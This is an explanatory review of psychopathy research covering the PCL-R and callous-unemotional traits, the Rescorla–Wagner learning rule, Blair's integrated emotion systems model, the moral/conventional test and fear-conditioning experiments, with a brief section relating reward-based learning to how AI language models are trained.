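# Aversive Learning, the Amygdala and Punishment Insensitivity in Psychopathy, and What They Suggest About AI Training

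## Psychopathy and the learning terms used to study it

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines shallow emotion, callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. It does not involve hallucinations or losing touch with reality, and most people who commit crimes do not have it. One influential explanation is that psychopathy is a problem of learning. Most children find it unpleasant to see another child cry, and most people who lose money or get a scolding become warier of whatever led to it. On this view, people with psychopathy learn less from those experiences. Other psychologists attribute psychopathy to a problem with attention, or with fear alone. To test any of these explanations, researchers need a way to decide who has psychopathy, and the standard scoring method came from work in prisons. They also need terms for what a person has or has not learned,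 which come largely from animal laboratories.

### The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist. In the 1940s he described people who had superficial charm, good intelligence and no sign of delusion, but who showed no remorse or shame and seemed unable to love. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, stress that Cleckley defined psychopathy by these traits and thought a psychopath might never break the law. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, based a rating scale on Cleckley's description and published it in 1991 as the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). He developed it by studying prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did.

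A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file and scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present). The total runs from 0 to 40, and researchers usually reserve the word "psychopath" for scores of 30 or more, though *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young Swedish offenders, mentions a proposal to use 25 in Europe. Different raters usually give the same person similar scores. In *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders*, researchers rated about a sixth of the prisoners twice, with an agreement coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sanz-García and colleagues judge that the evidence favours a continuum, so the cut-off is a convenience, and prisoners who score 29 and 31 differ in degree rather than in kind.

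Eighteen of the 20 items fall into two factors, which are groups of items that tend to rise and fall together. *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists the items in each. Factor 1, called affective-interpersonal, has eight items: superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2, called impulsive-antisocial, has ten. Five describe lifestyle: proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others and having no realistic long-term goals. The other five describe antisocial behaviour: poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release and criminal versatility (committing many kinds of offence). The remaining two items, promiscuity and short-lived marriages, belong to neither factor.

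People with the same total score can have very different traits. One person could reach 30 with all 20 points on Factor 2, all 4 points on the two items outside both factors, and only 6 of the 16 points on Factor 1. Another could reach it with all 16 points on Factor 1 and 14 from the other items. An experiment would put both in its "psychopathy" group, but a theory about missing guilt and empathy fits the second person, a smooth liar, much better than the first, a chaotic repeat offender. Studies that report the two factors separately are therefore more useful.

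Researchers also disagree over whether crime belongs in the definition of psychopathy. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* describes a three-factor model that drops nearly all the criminal items and treats crime as a consequence of psychopathy. Frick (2022), in *Some critical considerations in applying the construct of psychopathy to research*, reviews other competing models, including a "triarchic" model that adds boldness, and concludes that no single model settles which traits are necessary and sufficient.

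This dispute affects how studies of punishment learning should be interpreted. A prisoner scores on "revocation of conditional release" because the authorities released him on conditions and he broke them. Many high scorers have therefore failed to learn from at least one large punishment before any experiment begins. If researchers then find that high scorers learn poorly from punishment, the finding can help explain callousness only if it also holds for the affective items.

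Most psychiatric manuals do not include psychopathy as a diagnosis. The closest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which is based mainly on behavior. In *Key challenges in neurocognitive assessment of individuals with antisocial personality disorder*, Griem, Kolla and Tully (2022) estimate that about a third of people with that diagnosis also meet the criteria for psychopathy, and that these people start offending earlier and commit a wider range of offenses, and more severe ones, than the rest.

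### Callous-unemotional traits in the young

Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, state that children cannot present with psychopathy. Children can, however, have callous-unemotional traits, which are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. These traits correspond to the affective part of the PCL-R and indicate a higher risk of psychopathy in adulthood. The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits is the most widely used measure of them, according to *Factorial Structure of the Parent-Reported Version of the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits*.

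In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association added callous–unemotional traits to its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, as an extra label for conduct disorder, the diagnosis for young people who persistently violate others' rights or serious rules. According to *The prospective usefulness of callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder*, a clinician applies the label when a young person shows at least two of four signs (lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, shallow affect, unconcern about performance) for at least 12 months and in several relationships and settings. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has a similar label with a fifth sign, which Frick reports as "a reduced sensitivity to punishment". When researchers select children partly by that sign, the children's insensitivity to punishment is hardly a new finding.

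### Prisoners, patients and students

Students and members of the public rarely have institutional files, so researchers who study them mostly use questionnaires. The common ones are the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure. All of them ask people to describe themselves, which is a problem because pathological lying is one of the traits of psychopathy. Questionnaire scores agree only moderately with PCL-R ratings of the same people, and agree least on the affective and interpersonal traits of Factor 1, which matter most to a theory of callousness.

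The thresholds vary as well. Among the studies that Sanz-García and colleagues pooled, one classified students as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least 8 of 16 Levenson items, while another required a total score two standard deviations above the average on a different questionnaire. The pooled prevalence was 4.5% across 16 samples and 11,497 adults, but 1.2% when measured with the PCL-R. Some people in the "high psychopathy" group of a questionnaire study would probably not qualify as psychopathic in a prison study.

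James Blair, the neuroscientist behind the best-known learning theory of psychopathy, goes further and leaves healthy volunteers out of his evidence altogether. In *Dysfunctional neurocognition in individuals with clinically significant psychopathic traits*, Blair (2019) supports this decision with an example from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A stronger response to reward in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, is associated with more impulsiveness in healthy people but less in patients with ADHD, so extrapolating from healthy people to patients would get the direction of the effect wrong.

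Drug use complicates findings from prison samples. Many prisoners have used drugs heavily, and Blair notes that drug abuse is associated with weaker brain responses to rewards other than drugs. A prisoner who barely responds to winning money may do so because of his drug history rather than psychopathy. Clinic samples of adolescents are hard to compare with adult samples because researchers group the participants differently. Imaging studies of young people typically compare patients who have conduct disorder with other young people, and only sometimes test whether callous-unemotional traits change the result. Studies of adults typically compare offenders with higher and lower PCL-R scores and ignore psychiatric diagnosis. If teenagers and adults then seem to differ, the reason may be age or the choice of comparison group.

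All this distorts some findings more than others, depending on what researchers measure. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. People with more psychopathic traits did worse, regardless of the population or type of measure. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, by contrast, the link between psychopathy and violence and aggression was stronger for questionnaires than for clinical ratings, perhaps because people who admit to callousness on one form will also admit to aggression on another. Results from students are useful, but researchers should check them in prisoners before basing a theory of psychopathy on them.

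### Two ways of learning from bad outcomes

In Pavlovian learning, a signal comes to predict an outcome. A patient who has had a painful filling tenses at the whine of the drill on the next visit, before the drill touches a tooth. The pain is the unconditioned stimulus, which is unpleasant without any training, and the whine is the conditioned stimulus, which became unpleasant because pain followed it. The patient's actions caused neither the whine nor the pain. Fear conditioning is the laboratory version, usually with a picture or tone instead of the whine and a mild shock instead of the pain.

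In instrumental learning, a learner's action causes an outcome, and that outcome changes how the learner acts later. A cook who grabs a hot pan by its bare handle burns her hand, and next time she reaches for a cloth.

Real situations often involve both. A child who snatches a toy and makes its owner cry can learn that snatching causes crying, and can also come to feel bad just thinking about snatching. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* attributes to Blair the view that a victim's distress plays the same role here as the pain does at the dentist's.

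In learning theory, punishment is any consequence that makes the action before it less likely to happen again. It can be a shock, a lost coin or a frown, and nobody has to intend it. By this definition, a prison sentence that doesn't change behavior isn't punishment. In practice, therefore, researchers say they are punishing an action when they attach an unpleasant consequence to it, and then test whether the person stops.

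Passive avoidance is learning to withhold a response that has brought punishment. In a typical task, numbers appear on a screen one at a time. Pressing a button wins money for some numbers and loses money for others, and the player has to learn by trial and error when not to press. In reversal learning, the player chooses between two pictures, one of which is usually rewarded. Once the player has settled on that picture, the experimenter switches the reward to the other one without saying so. If a person does well before the switch but badly after it, that would suggest trouble giving up an old choice rather than trouble learning in general.

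Punishment insensitivity means continuing an action despite its bad consequences, whatever the cause. For example, a player who keeps pressing for a losing number may barely mind the loss. He may mind it but fail to connect it with that number, or he may know that the number loses but be too intent on winning to notice it on the screen. The error count does not distinguish between these causes.

### A rule for learning from surprise

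A short formula makes some of these differences exact. It is the simplest form of what psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current estimate of how good or bad a signal or an action is. The latest outcome is r, which is positive for gains and negative for losses. The prediction error, r − V, is the gap between the actual and expected outcomes. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the learner closes with each update. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old V.

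Suppose a player knows nothing about a number, so V = 0, and pressing for it loses 10 points, so r = −10. Let α be 0.2. The prediction error is −10 − 0 = −10, and a fifth of that is −2, so the new V is −2. If the player presses again and loses again, the error is only −10 − (−2) = −8, because the loss is less surprising, and V moves to −3.6. With enough repetition, V levels off near −10.

There are at least two ways to weaken this learner. One is to lower α, so that it learns less from each loss. Another is to shrink r, so that a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 5. The table compares all three learners.

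| Learner | After 1 loss | After 10 losses | After 50 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0.2, r = −10) | −2.0 | −8.9 | −10.0 |
| Slow (α = 0.05, r = −10) | −0.5 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| Muted (α = 0.2, r = −5) | −1.0 | −4.5 | −5.0 |

After ten losses, the slow learner and the muted learner look nearly alike and would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After fifty, the slow learner has almost caught up with the ordinary one, while the muted learner stays at half the true value however often the loss recurs. The formula covers learning but not choice, so someone with a perfectly accurate V may still press the button if a prize tempts him enough.

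### Two brain regions

Most brain research on this question concerns two regions. One is the amygdala, a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe that helps attach good or bad value to things. Information about the signal and the outcome converges there, which a Pavlovian link requires. According to *The amygdala–insula–medial prefrontal cortex–lateral prefrontal cortex pathway and its disorders*, the amygdala forms positive associations as well as negative ones, although people often call it a fear centre.

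The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, represents the value of each option when a person makes a choice. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* cites case studies of patients with injuries there whose personality and capacity for empathy changed profoundly, while their intelligence and memory remained intact. In terms of the formula, the amygdala helps a person learn V and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps them use it.

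### The same terms in AI training

Engineers train some AI systems with update rules from the same family, where r comes from a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does or experiences. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict human-written text, a stage called pretraining. In preference training, people or other models then compare its answers, and developers adjust it to give more answers like the preferred ones.

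A child can learn from a playmate's crying, a parent's anger and a stinging hand, while a language model learns from text and scores. For both, we can ask which signals make a learner care about harm to others and what happens without them.

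## The integrated emotion systems model

When a child hits a playmate, an adult may scold or smack him, and the playmate may cry. Theories that explain psychopathy as a learning problem disagree about which consequence teaches most children not to hit. The earliest theories focused on the punishment. James Blair has argued since the 1990s that the crying matters more. His integrated emotion systems model tries to explain weak learning from either consequence in terms of the same few brain regions.

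### Low fear

In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken published a study of anxiety in people psychologists then called sociopaths, and argued that they have unusually little fear. According to this low-fear hypothesis, punishment normally teaches a child to fear the forbidden act, so the child holds back even when nobody is watching. A child who is hard to frighten learns less restraint from the same scoldings, though he can still be clever, know the rules and enjoy sweets and praise as much as anyone.

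Don Fowles, another American psychologist, developed the idea in the 1980s. He borrowed the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray's distinction between a brain system that halts behavior at signs of punishment and one that drives behavior toward reward, and he located the fault only in the halting system. In *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) quote his claim that people with psychopathy "show no deficit in reward learning" and interpret his account as allowing for better reward learning than average. Fowles made the theory easier to refute by specifying which system should be normal as well as which should be weak.

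Fear of punishment is a problematic explanation of how children come to care about hurting others. Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, takes this argument from the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman. A smack rarely comes at the moment of the offense, and only if someone willing to give it is around. Learners attach fear to whatever best predicts the pain, which in a household that uses physical punishment is usually the parent who delivers it. A boy in such a household may come to fear his father without becoming any more wary of hurting his sister. He can learn that wariness better from his sister's crying, which starts at once and happens nearly every time he hurts her.

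### The violence inhibition mechanism

Blair's first theory, published in 1995, proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism, which makes an attacker stop when he sees a sad face or hears sobbing. Ethologists, who study animal behavior, had described something similar in dogs. A dog that is losing a fight may bare its throat, and the winner then usually breaks off the attack. The human attacker doesn't have to work out what the victim is feeling in order to stop. Because hitting and crying keep occurring together, the thought of hitting eventually triggers the mechanism too, before anyone gets hurt. A child with a weak mechanism would be less likely to stop when a victim cried, and less likely to learn from the crying not to hit.

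Ten years later, Blair replaced this theory with a broader one, the integrated emotion systems model. In *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, Blair (2005) first compared four theories with what neuroscientists had found about emotion and attention in general, and then set out the new model. The four were the violence inhibition mechanism, the low-fear hypothesis, a theory about frontal lobe damage and a theory about attention.

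Blair's earlier theory, which proposed a mechanism that responds only to other people's distress, was too narrow. People with psychopathy also do badly on tasks that have no victim. They tend to react less to a signal that predicts something painful, and they keep making responses that lose them points. Low fear can explain both results, but it gives no special importance to a victim's distress. The amygdala could connect the two theories. Damage to it impairs both fear conditioning and the recognition of fearful faces, and most brain imaging studies of healthy people found that sad and fearful faces change its activity.

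### From a blow to a bad feeling

Suppose a four-year-old boy hits a girl to get her toy truck, and she cries. In Blair's model, her sobs and frightened face are unconditioned stimuli, like pain. The boy's temporal cortex represents what he has just done. His amygdala contains units that represent reward and units that represent punishment, and her crying activates the punishment units while his temporal cortex still represents the blow. Connections between units that are active together grow stronger (Hebbian learning), so after a few such episodes, the thought of hitting activates the punishment units by itself.

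The amygdala then sends this expectation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where it affects the boy's choices. The next time he wants a toy, he can hit, ask or wait, and hitting now comes with the expectation of something unpleasant. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, calls the result an "automatic moral attitude", which the boy doesn't need to reason his way to.

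Whether the boy hits the girl depends on how much her distress matters to him. Suppose getting the truck is worth +6 to him and her distress is worth −10. Once he has learned both, hitting is worth −4. Asking politely works a third of the time and upsets nobody, so it is worth +2, and he asks. For a second boy, her distress is worth only −3. Hitting is then worth +3, more than asking, so he hits. He does it to get the truck, and he may be calm, like the girl and be able to say that she is sad.

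Psychologists call this instrumental aggression, as in a mugging, and contrast it with reactive aggression, an angry outburst at a threat or frustration, as in road rage. Blair points out that several psychiatric and neurological conditions raise the risk of reactive aggression, whereas psychopathy raises the risk of both kinds. A theory that attributed psychopathy to bad temper or poor self-control would therefore not explain the instrumental aggression.

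The amygdala also sends signals back to the temporal cortex. When the amygdala responds to something, it strengthens the cortex's representation of it, so emotional things stand out. This makes an ordinary child more likely to notice a trembling lip. A child whose amygdala responds weakly may both care less about the lip and be slower to see it, which makes it hard to tell an emotional problem from an attentional one.

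Blair's chapter on development lists three ways in which the amygdala could fail. It might receive too little input from unpleasant events, its neurons might respond weakly to normal input, or they might be poor at strengthening connections however active they are. He expected all three to have similar effects and doubted that anyone would soon tell them apart. But the learning formula suggests that the first two would shrink r and produce a muted learner, while the third would lower α and produce a slow one. Only the slow learner could come to find hitting as unattractive as other children do, after seeing enough victims cry.

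Blair thinks the fault comes more from genes than from mistreatment. He cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genetic differences accounted for 67% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits at age seven. Abuse and neglect tend to make the amygdala respond more to threats, whereas he expects it to respond less in psychopathy. Poverty can still affect what a person with psychopathy does, because someone who is short of money has more reason to rob people. The twin result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because an inherited problem with attention would produce the same result.

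### Two forms of learning

Blair (2017), in *Emotion-based learning systems and the development of morality*, proposes that important parts of moral development rely on two forms of emotional learning. Stimulus-reinforcement learning, which depends on the amygdala, attaches a good or bad value to a thing or an act. This is how hitting comes to feel bad to the boy. Response-outcome learning links each available response to its results. The boy learns that hitting gets him the truck and makes the girl cry, while asking gets him the truck about one time in three. Blair's 2007 paper already contains most of this division. In that paper, the amygdala supplies expectations of reward or punishment, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the expected outcome so that other systems can choose a response.

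Both forms differ from stimulus-response learning, in which a person learns to press the left button for a green square and the right button for a blue one because the experimenter says "correct" or "wrong". The squares themselves do not become good or bad. Blair and colleagues say that people with psychopathy learn this kind of rule normally but have difficulty attaching value to the stimulus itself. The theory depends on this contrast, because if people with psychopathy were equally bad at both kinds of learning, a general learning problem would explain the results without any reference to emotion.

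Outcomes can also change, as when the girl's parents move away and the next child the boy hits is bigger and hits back. To handle such cases, Blair's chapter on development adds units in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and overlaps the ventromedial region. These units calculate a kind of prediction error by comparing the outcome the amygdala predicts with the actual outcome. If the two differ, the units disrupt the old connection so that a new one can form. Poor reversal learning is therefore weak evidence about which part is at fault, because the trouble could come from the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex or the pathway between them.

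### Where the model and low fear disagree

The amygdala also forms positive associations, so a poorly working one should weaken learning from reward too. Fowles expected reward learning to be normal or better. Blair, Morton and colleagues tested this in English prisons with 21 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R and 19 who scored 20 or less. Each of ten pictures had a hidden value between −1,600 and +1,600 points. The men chose between two pictures at a time and then saw how many points they had won or lost. Choosing the lower-valued picture counted as an error, even if both won points.

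| Choice between | Errors, psychopathy group | Errors, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Two losing pictures | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Two winning pictures | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| One winning, one losing | 8.8% | 4.0% |

The psychopathy group did worse on every kind of choice, and worst by far when both pictures lost points. Errors on those choices rose with both factors of the PCL-R, but the impulsive-antisocial score added no predictive value once the researchers accounted for the affective-interpersonal score. The men's criminal records alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the effect.

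The result for reward is much less secure. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The standard errors they report suggest that the gap between the groups on winning pictures would have missed significance in an ordinary two-tailed test. They also could not take full drug histories. A reward deficit would count against Fowles. However, the researchers acknowledge that the model is compatible with either a general weakness or one confined to punishment, so normal reward learning would not have refuted Blair. A more specific prediction, that the closeness of the two values would affect the psychopathy group differently, did fail.

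The two accounts disagree more sharply about distress. On a pure low-fear account, a victim's crying affects a child mainly because it signals that an angry adult is coming. On Blair's account, the child finds the crying unpleasant even when no adult will find out. People with psychopathy should therefore respond weakly to a stranger's fear or sadness that poses no threat to them, and several experiments report that they do. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* adds that, because happy faces act as rewards in the model, people with psychopathy should also learn less from pleasing others.

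Blair cites research by Wootton, Frick and colleagues in 1997, in which parenting that encourages empathy was associated with less antisocial behavior in most children, but not in those with callous-unemotional traits. We would expect this if pointing out a victim's feelings works only on children who care about those feelings. However, the researchers didn't assign parents to a method, and parents may give up on gentle explanations when a child ignores them.

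### The moral/conventional test

Children learn many rules, and only some of them protect other people. Hitting a classmate breaks a moral rule because it harms someone. Leaving the classroom without permission breaks a conventional rule, which keeps the school orderly. Researchers ask children whether each act is wrong, and then whether it would be all right if the teacher said everyone could do it. From the age of about three and a quarter, children usually answer that leaving the room would then be fine but hitting would not.

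This is a useful test for Blair because a theory based only on punishment can't easily explain the children's answers. Adults punish both kinds of offense, so if children learned all rules from scolding, they should feel much the same about both, and a teacher's permission should remove the objection to both. In Blair's model, children also associate hitting with the victim's distress, which permission doesn't prevent. A child who cares little about that distress can rely only on the rule, so he should find it hard to distinguish hitting from leaving the room, especially once the rule is removed.

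Blair's 1995 experiment compared ten patients with psychopathy and ten without in British high-security hospitals. The patients with psychopathy distinguished much less between moral transgressions, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as leaving the room. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. The theory suggests that they should see hitting as being as permissible as leaving the room, but these men said that both were wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed. Children with high callous-unemotional traits seem to make the opposite mistake. According to *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions*, they say that hitting is as acceptable as leaving the classroom when both are permitted.

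Blair also compares psychopathy with autism. Children with autism often have marked difficulty with planning and mental flexibility, yet they pass the moral/conventional distinction test. In his studies, people with psychopathy fail it, although they have no general difficulty with planning or flexibility. If both results hold, telling moral rules from conventional ones depends more on emotion than on abstract reasoning.

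The result for psychopathy has not held up well. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, gave a modified version of the test to 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners beforehand how many of the listed acts were moral violations, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, although some component scores and IQ did. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* lists several studies that agree with Blair, including one by Dolan and Fullam, and contrasts them with one by Cima and colleagues, in which offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Cima's result makes a broad inability to tell right from wrong less likely, but it is not a failed replication of Blair's because the task was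 different.

Philosophers have criticized the test as well. It treats moral rules as serious, independent of authority and based on a victim's welfare, but *Psychopaths and blame* argues that these features often don't occur together. Pinching someone causes pain but is probably less serious than blocking a freeway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, though the rule against punching people is clearly moral. Someone who gives unusual answers on the test may therefore have an unusual view of authority rather than a general problem with morality.

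The 2012 result weakens Blair's model less than it weakens the claim that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. Anyone can learn from conversation and television which acts people call immoral, and a version of the test with a fixed number of moral acts mostly measures that knowledge. Blair's model is about how unpleasant people find a victim's distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate the two by asking some participants whether they found an act acceptable themselves and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits appeared to affect both kinds of judgment, but the participants were paid online volunteers rather than prisoners. The moral/conventional test, once among the best evidence for Blair's theory, now gives it only modest support, and most of the evidence comes from direct measures of how people respond to distress.

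### Splitting the amygdala

A theory that the amygdala works poorly in psychopathy has to explain why some of its functions survive. Blair acknowledged in 2007 that people with psychopathy can read someone's state of mind from their eyes, an ability that seems to involve the amygdala. Moul, Killcross and Dadds (2012), in *A model of differential amygdala activation in psychopathy*, go further and call the idea of a single amygdala function untenable. They propose that psychopathy affects the amygdala's nuclei differently, with the basolateral amygdala underactive and the central amygdala about as active as in other people, or more so.

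According to *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes*, a person with an underactive basolateral amygdala would still learn that an action is rewarded, but would have only a vague representation of the reward. This does no harm as long as the outcome stays the same. In a devaluation test, an animal learns to work for a particular food and is then fed that food until it no longer wants any. Ordinarily it slows down, because it knows which food the action produces, but an animal with a vague representation keeps working.

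In Blair's model, the girl's crying never made hitting unpleasant enough for the boy with the truck. According to Moul and colleagues, he could instead learn in a general way that hitting brings rewards, then fail to adjust when the consequences change, for example when the girl stops wanting to play with him. To an observer he would seem indifferent to her. One advantage of the theory, according to Moul and colleagues, is that it could reconcile emotional and attentional explanations of psychopathy.

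The evidence for the theory is indirect. In the serotonin study, a drug that stimulates one type of serotonin receptor made behavior less sensitive to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But the drug circulated through the whole body, so the effect may not have come from the basolateral amygdala. Fear conditioning is also difficult for the theory to explain. Blair's chapter attributes it mainly to the central nucleus, which Moul and colleagues say works normally in psychopathy, yet weak conditioned fear is one of the findings they set out to explain. For their theory to account for it, the weakness would have to begin in the basolateral amygdala, before the signal reaches the central nucleus. Testing this in people requires measuring two small neighboring structures separately, and few brain scans of people with psychopathy have been precise enough to do this.

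### Revisions since 2018

Blair has since narrowed what his theory covers. Blair (2018), in *Traits of empathy and anger*, treats low empathy and excessive anger as separate routes to aggression. Low empathy, which he associates with psychopathy, raises the risk of goal-directed aggression, while excessive anger raises the risk of reactive aggression. In 2007 he had stressed that people with psychopathy show both kinds of aggression. The newer division makes it easier to explain how someone could have one problem without the other, but it requires two explanations for a prisoner who has both.

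He has also become more cautious about reward. By 2019 he considered weak responses to reward a separate problem from weak responses to distress. He found weak reward responses fairly consistently in adolescents with conduct problems, many of whom also have ADHD, but some studies of adults with psychopathy reported unusually strong responses and others unusually weak ones. He therefore no longer fully supports the prediction that once distinguished his model from Fowles's, at least for adults.

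The most recent statement, *A cognitive neuroscience approach to understanding aggression and its treatment* (Blair, Habel and colleagues, 2025), is broader still. It discusses an overactive response to threat, poor control of emotion and faults in the mechanisms for choosing when to be aggressive, both in irritable, hostile and impulsive people and in people with psychopathy. Weak learning from a victim's distress fits best under the choice of when to be aggressive, since it changes what an attack is worth to the attacker. If so, a hot-tempered offender with a low Factor 1 score might not have the learning problem described in the original model.

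## Fear conditioning experiments

The low-fear hypothesis and Blair's model give different explanations for why most children dislike making others cry, but both predict that a person with psychopathy will be slow to fear a signal that comes just before an electric shock. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly on small groups of male offenders. Most of the early results matched the prediction, but those of a brain-scanning experiment published in 2016 did not. In the same year, other researchers argued that someone whose body reacts weakly to a threat may still feel afraid.

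### The standard procedure

In a typical experiment, a man sits at a screen with electrodes on one hand while two unfamiliar faces appear one at a time, often dozens of times each. A shock follows one face, the danger cue, but never the other, the safe cue. The researchers adjust the shock's strength for each man beforehand so that everyone finds it about equally painful. After a few rounds, most people sweat slightly more at the danger cue than at the safe one.

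The researchers measure this response in the seconds before the shock arrives, so that they don't mistake pain for anticipation. They then subtract the response to the safe cue, because some people sweat at almost any picture and would otherwise seem to have learned to fear one particular face.

Skin conductance, the usual measure of sweating, isn't specific to fear. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* (Centifanti, Gillespie and Thomson, 2021) notes that it also rises with attention, excitement and mental effort. Some experiments therefore add a startle test. A sudden burst of noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are already afraid, so a stronger blink during the danger cue is better evidence of fear than sweat alone. Many researchers also ask participants how pleasant each face is and how likely a shock is to follow it.

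### From buzzers to brain scans

Lykken (1957) used two buzzers instead of faces. He divided a few dozen people diagnosed with sociopathy by how well they fit Cleckley's description, and compared them with people without the diagnosis. Those who fit the description best sweated less than the comparison group when they heard the buzzer that preceded a shock. Lykken expressed each response as a proportion of the same person's response to the shock itself, so people who sweat little in general would not count as fearless.

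He also calculated separate scores for reactivity and conditioning. The reactivity score was the person's average response to the buzzer during the fourth to seventh conditioning trials. For the conditioning score, he subtracted from this average the person's responses before the shocks began and after they had stopped for a while. Someone who barely reacts to any buzzer would have a low reactivity score even if he had learned as much as everyone else. Later researchers have not always distinguished low reactivity from poor learning.

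In *Psychopathy and physiological responses to threat of an aversive stimulus* (1978), Robert Hare and two colleagues used a threat that participants did not have to learn to predict. The participants watched a countdown and knew that something unpleasant would happen at the end. As the moment approached, men with psychopathy showed a smaller rise in skin conductance, but their hearts sped up more. Some psychologists interpreted the faster heartbeat as a sign of coping. If so, the men had noticed the threat and "fearless" would be a poor description of them. Two later conditioning experiments in Germany did not find the difference in heart rate, though neither used a countdown.

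The first of those studies was *Aversive Pavlovian conditioning in psychopaths*, by Herta Flor, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues (2002). They showed faces to about ten men with high PCL-R scores and a similar number of healthy men, and paired one of the faces with a foul smell. The men with psychopathy did not come to blink harder or tense their frown muscles more when they saw that face. Electrical recordings from the scalp suggested that they paid at least as much attention to the faces as the healthy men did. However, a bad smell may cause disgust rather than fear, as members of the same research group later acknowledged.

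Birbaumer, Veit and colleagues (2005), in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, replaced the smell with painful pressure and scanned the brains of 10 offenders with psychopathy and 10 healthy men. In the healthy men, the danger cue activated the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, as well as the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which respond to unpleasant events. The offenders showed no significant response in these regions, and their skin conductance did not differ between the faces. Their brain response to the pain itself seemed normal.

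*Fear conditioning in psychopaths* (Rothemund, Ziegler and colleagues, 2012) used electric shocks and the startle test. It compared 11 offenders on bail or parole with 11 healthy men who had answered notices in a university and local supermarkets. Everyone saw one face, the danger cue, 48 times, each time with a shock. The healthy men blinked harder at a noise during the danger face than during the safe one, but the offenders did not, at any stage of the learning phase. The startle difference between the two faces varied significantly with the group, which makes this the clearest evidence for weak conditioning in any of these experiments.

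The skin conductance results are less clear. According to the paper's summary, the offenders failed to distinguish between the faces on this measure as well. In the detailed results, they sweated less than the healthy men overall, but there was a robust difference between the faces across both groups, and its size did not differ significantly between groups. The offenders had also sweated less in the opening phase, before the shocks followed any particular face. Lykken's two scores would separate reactivity from learning here. The offenders had low reactivity, but their skin conductance gives little reason to think that they learned less.

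The two groups had similar pain thresholds, tolerated similar currents, and did not differ significantly in how painful they found the shock. During the opening phase, though, the offenders rated it as less unpleasant. In the learning formula, this would be a smaller r, which produces the muted learner. The difference in ratings disappeared once the learning phase began, so it is only weak evidence of a smaller r.

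### Knowing which face is dangerous

The offenders in these German studies knew which cues signaled pain. Those in Birbaumer's study could say how likely pain was after each face, and those in Rothemund's came to expect the shock more after the danger cue and less after the safe one. Rothemund's offenders also rated the danger cue as more unpleasant and more arousing, as the healthy men did.

A person can therefore learn a fact about danger without his body preparing for it. A burglar might know which house has a vicious dog and still climb the fence with dry palms. The men had seen the faces, told them apart and remembered which one came before the pain, so poor memory or low intelligence is unlikely to explain their weak responses. The results also fit Blair's claim that people with psychopathy learn rules normally but have trouble attaching value to the stimulus itself.

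In a paper also titled *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) asked which psychopathic traits go with this pattern. They tested 14 violent or sexual offenders in two German high-security psychiatric hospitals, all with PCL-R scores between 25 and 34. The danger cue was a face, followed half the time by a shock to the thumb. The men reliably identified the dangerous face, but as a group they sweated no more at it than at the safe one and did not rate it as more unpleasant.

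Among the 11 men with usable skin recordings, those with higher total scores distinguished less between the faces in the first half of the learning phase, a very strong correlation (−0.76). It weakened to −0.28 in the second half and was no longer statistically significant. The men as a group showed no conditioning in either half, which counts against the explanation that high scorers learned slowly and eventually caught up.

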